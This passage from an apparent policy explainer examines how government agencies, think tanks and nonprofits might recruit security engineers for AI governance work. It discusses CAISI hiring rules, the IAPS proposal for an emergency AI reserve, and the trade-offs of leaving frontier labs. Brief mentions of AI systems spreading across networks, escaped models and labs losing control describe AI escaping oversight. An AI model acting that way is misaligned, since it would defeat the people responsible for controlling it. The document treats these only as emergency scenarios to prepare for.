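The Agent Security job at CAISI had the most open rules. Applicants couldn't qualify through education; they needed one year of specialized experience at the right level, and finding or fixing security flaws counted. But NIST read only the first two pages of a résumé and gave no credit for a job unless the applicant listed the dates and hours worked. An engineer from a software company might leave out the hours and lose credit for ten years of experience.

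A few such filters can turn away most capable engineers. Suppose 100 of them read a job ad. Half assume it is for policy researchers, half of the rest lack a required policy record, and half of those who remain give up at the writing sample. Only 12 or 13 apply. Dropping one requirement would double that number if the filters were independent, but the real gain would probably be smaller because engineers who have never done policy research are also likely to lack a writing sample.

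None of the four notices mentions an unpaid work test, though an employer can add one after the first screening. A test can help engineers without publications because it measures their skill directly. For example, a think tank could describe a flawed method of checking a chip's location and ask how a smuggler would cheat. But an engineer who takes an unpaid eight-hour test does about $500 of free work, at the median wage for US security analysts of about $62 an hour. Paying 20 finalists at that rate would cost the employer about $10,000.

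### Direct hiring and borrowed staff

Federal agencies normally rate and rank applicants before a manager can choose among them. Government Executive's *Expedited STEM and cybersecurity hiring authority extended* (2024) explains that the government's personnel office lets agencies skip this step when candidates are scarce or hiring needs are significant. CAISI used this exception, called direct-hire authority, for both of its 2026 jobs. Everyone who met the minimum requirements for the Agent Security job was referred to the official making the selection, with no preference for veterans.

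The "severe shortage" in CAISI's notices is a legal ground for direct hiring, so the phrase is weak evidence that CAISI's own searches had failed. Direct hiring leaves most other obstacles in place. NIST still required a degree and a current clearance for the cyber offense job, and direct hiring by itself doesn't raise the salary.

Hiring isn't always fast. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on finding experts in an AI emergency, cites one expert who said direct federal hiring can take as little as several days in rare cases, not counting clearances and other checks. Other expedited federal routes routinely take three to six months.

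The hiring authority gives CAISI no advantage over other agencies that have it. CISA used it in 2026 to recruit people who test defenses by attacking them. The USAJOBS listing *Information Technology Cybersecurity Specialist (INFOSEC)* offers them a career appointment, while CAISI's jobs last at most four years without a new competition. An engineer who wants to do offensive work for the government may prefer CISA for the job security.

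An agency can also bring in experts temporarily. In December 2025, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited experts to register interest in federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements or collaborations with nonprofits. A guest post could suit a professor who wants to test AI agents for a year and then return to a university. NIST didn't give the length, pay or number of these posts.

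The Intergovernmental Personnel Act also lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies and share the cost, but it excludes for-profit companies, where most experienced security engineers work. The Pentagon has a separate exchange program that includes companies, and IAPS recommends that Congress consider a similar program for AI security.

### A reserve for emergencies

IAPS's main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps. A federal office would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, arrange their security clearances in advance and train them together, perhaps twice a year. The experts would keep their usual jobs until an emergency, such as the theft of a model or an AI system spreading across networks.

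Reservists would be "special government employees", who can serve up to 130 days in any 365. This status would let an employer keep paying a reservist's normal salary during government service, so the engineer might lose no income. It also relaxes some conflict-of-interest rules, but an engineer with OpenAI shares would probably still need a waiver to investigate an escaped OpenAI model.

Clearances take so long that the office would have to start them well before an emergency. IAPS also proposes a fast track for AI security experts and wider use of interim clearances, which can save several months. But some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that they can do little useful work.

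Officials often reject applicants who used illegal drugs within the past year. IAPS suggests shortening that period for highly qualified experts, or granting waivers when an agency can document that it needs a particular person. Neither change would help foreign citizens, and the report leaves the question of how to hire them for future research.

A first Top Secret clearance costs the agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 reservists would cost at least $1 million. Paying each of them for 30 days in the first year, at the midpoint of CAISI's Agent Security salary range (about $613 a working day), would add $3.7 million. The $4.7 million total excludes training, benefits and the office that runs the reserve. Employing 200 people full-time that year with the same salaries and clearances would cost about $33 million.

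The reserve is therefore much cheaper in total but more expensive per day of work. In that first year the government would pay about $780 for each day a reservist served, compared with about $630 for a full-time employee. A reserve makes sense if the government needs 200 experts at once, but only rarely; if it needs 20 experts every week, it should hire them full-time.

A similar program, the National Defense Executive Reserve, has failed before. It was a Cold War pool of volunteers, mostly from industry, that the government never activated. A 1983 review found low membership, uneven recruiting and training, little funding, and assignments too vague to prepare for. The choice of agency could also affect recruitment. Several researchers at frontier labs told IAPS they would be less likely to join a program run by the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department.

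No agency appears to have set up the reserve. In October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has no visible role in the force.

Even a successful reserve would do little for everyday governance. IAPS designed it for crisis responses lasting days or weeks, and its list of skills includes checking chip locations and shutting down models safely. Its members wouldn't help write treaties or review bills while they waited for an emergency. The government could use the reserve's cleared experts for reviews between emergencies, but it would then have to fund a part-time advisory service.

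### Changes for nonprofits

A nonprofit can pay engineers on a separate scale. RAND does something close to this, since its security residency pays more than its policy residency. Suppose a think tank with 20 researchers needs to offer an engineer $40,000 more than the researchers earn. The extra pay costs $40,000 a year if only the engineer receives it, and $840,000 if the researchers do too. Policy staff with as much experience may resent a separate scale, though an employer could publish both scales and explain how it set them.

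Part-time jobs could attract independent consultants or engineers near retirement. In its 2025 notice, RAND offered to consider anyone able to work at least 20 hours a week, although it preferred full-time staff. Part-time work is less useful to an engineer with a full-time corporate job, whose employer may also forbid outside work. Both RAND notices allowed fully remote work, which would help an engineer who can't move to Washington. But someone who attacks chips needs laboratory equipment, and classified work usually requires a secure building.

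Hiring a senior security engineer first may also help, because that person can write better job postings, judge later candidates and check their work. A think tank run by economists can't easily judge whether a candidate understands hardware attacks. IAPS describes the same weakness in government, where hiring managers may not be able to tell one specialized AI security skill from another.

A senior engineer is also the hardest person to find, as Open Philanthropy learned during its 16-month search. An employer could start by paying one for a few days to rewrite the job notice and interview the finalists. This would cost little, and the engineer might conclude that the employer needs a different kind of hire. For example, a group that runs tests on cloud computers may need an infrastructure engineer to keep its systems reliable more than it needs a security specialist.

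### Recruiting from CISA

AI governance organizations had a good chance to recruit from CISA in 2025. About 1,000 people had quit or been laid off from the agency by June, according to IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025). Many knew both computer security and government, a combination these organizations rarely find. Nobody appears to have tracked how many joined one.

That chance has mostly passed. CISA is no longer shrinking and now competes for some of the same people. In September 2026 it was preparing to bring in about 250 employees to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). These prospective hires were still waiting for clearance, and CISA was prioritizing operational teams and regional staff (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

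A think tank could offer an immediate start to an engineer at an agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure, because many think tank jobs don't need a clearance. The public might gain little from that move, and might lose if the engineer only had memos to write. People who left the agency in 2025 and now work for private companies are better to approach, as are staff who have already decided to leave.

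### Should engineers move at all?

Chaver calls security work at a frontier lab "the most direct way" to work on the problems she considers most neglected. A lab's engineers can change how the company stores its weights or who can access them, while a think tank can only recommend such changes. She adds that lab work focuses on urgent, short-term needs, which leaves room for outsiders to develop defenses that labs will need later. Those defenses have to be easy for labs to adopt, so outside groups need staff or advisers who know how labs operate.

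Her argument is strongest for protecting weights and weaker for compute verification. A lab's engineer could design a way to check how the lab uses its chips, but a regulator or a rival country would have reason to distrust a check the lab designed itself. Labs also have less commercial reason to develop such checks than to prevent theft of their weights.

RAND's report on model weights shows how much outsiders can achieve. According to Chaver, it became a voluntary industry standard that frontier labs cite in their safety policies. It is harder to tell how much the report has affected the labs' defenses, because a lab can cite RAND's security levels without reaching the higher ones.

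The report also depended on interviews with eight senior security staff who had stayed in the labs. They helped create a common standard without changing jobs, but RAND's own researchers had to find them, compare their answers and write the report. The report is therefore evidence that security engineers can help by advising part-time as well as by moving.

The case for leaving frontier AI companies is mostly about independence. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urges safety-minded staff to quit. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough and sometimes conflicts with their aim of making the next model easier to ship. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit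 that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and says it needs more people.

Bengio was writing to researchers, whose departure may slightly slow a lab's next model. His argument applies less clearly to security engineers, because losing one may make the current model easier to steal, at least until the lab finds a replacement. Still, good security helps a lab keep building, so an engineer who thinks the lab should stop might reasonably refuse to provide it.

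In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton explains that he is joining METR because a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Benton was a safety researcher rather than a security engineer, but his move shows what an outside evaluator can offer a lab employee.

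Staff can also criticize a lab without leaving it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning about the race, important colleagues who stayed at the company publicly endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). A security engineer may be less free to do this, because a detailed public account of a lab's weaknesses could help thieves.

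Moving to government doesn't guarantee independence either. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the agency, CAISI, to the White House. In November ABC News reported that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about independence. An engineer at CAISI would be free of the labs' commercial interests but exposed to political pressure.

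| Choice for a lab's engineer | Independence | Access | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the lab | Low, because the lab pays the engineer and can limit what they publish | High, but only to one company's systems | Fast for changes the lab supports |
| Move to a governance organization | Higher toward labs, though funders or officials may have influence | Depends on what labs agree to share | Slow, since hiring takes months and adoption can take years |
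| Advise part-time | Limited by the main employer | Current knowledge, but much of it confidential | Fast for a short review, slow for a large project |

Part-time advice works best for a well-defined question, such as whether a draft standard has an obvious flaw. Twenty engineers who each give four hours a month provide 960 hours a year, a little less than half a full-time job. Together they could cover chips, networks, cryptography and physical security, which no single hire could. But none of them would have the uninterrupted months needed to build and test a prototype, and someone would have to organize the reviews and decide which advice to follow.

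A governance organization can also pay a specialist company for a single project. Chaver suggests that contractors could build prototypes to show policymakers what is possible. A contract makes more sense than a permanent job if the organization needs six months of hardware work and nothing similar afterward. The organization still needs at least one person who can tell good work from bad, or it may publish a contractor's mistake as its own finding. IAPS similarly says that federal agencies need enough expertise of their own to evaluate a contractor's work.

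The choice is different for the many security engineers who have never worked at a lab. An engineer at a bank gives up no inside access to a lab by moving and usually has no stake in a lab's success, so they can review a draft law or attack a proposed location check without a lab employee's conflicts of interest. A full-time job makes sense if the engineer enjoys the work and the organization has enough of it to fill a year. If the organization needs only a few reviews a year, the engineer can do them while staying at the bank.
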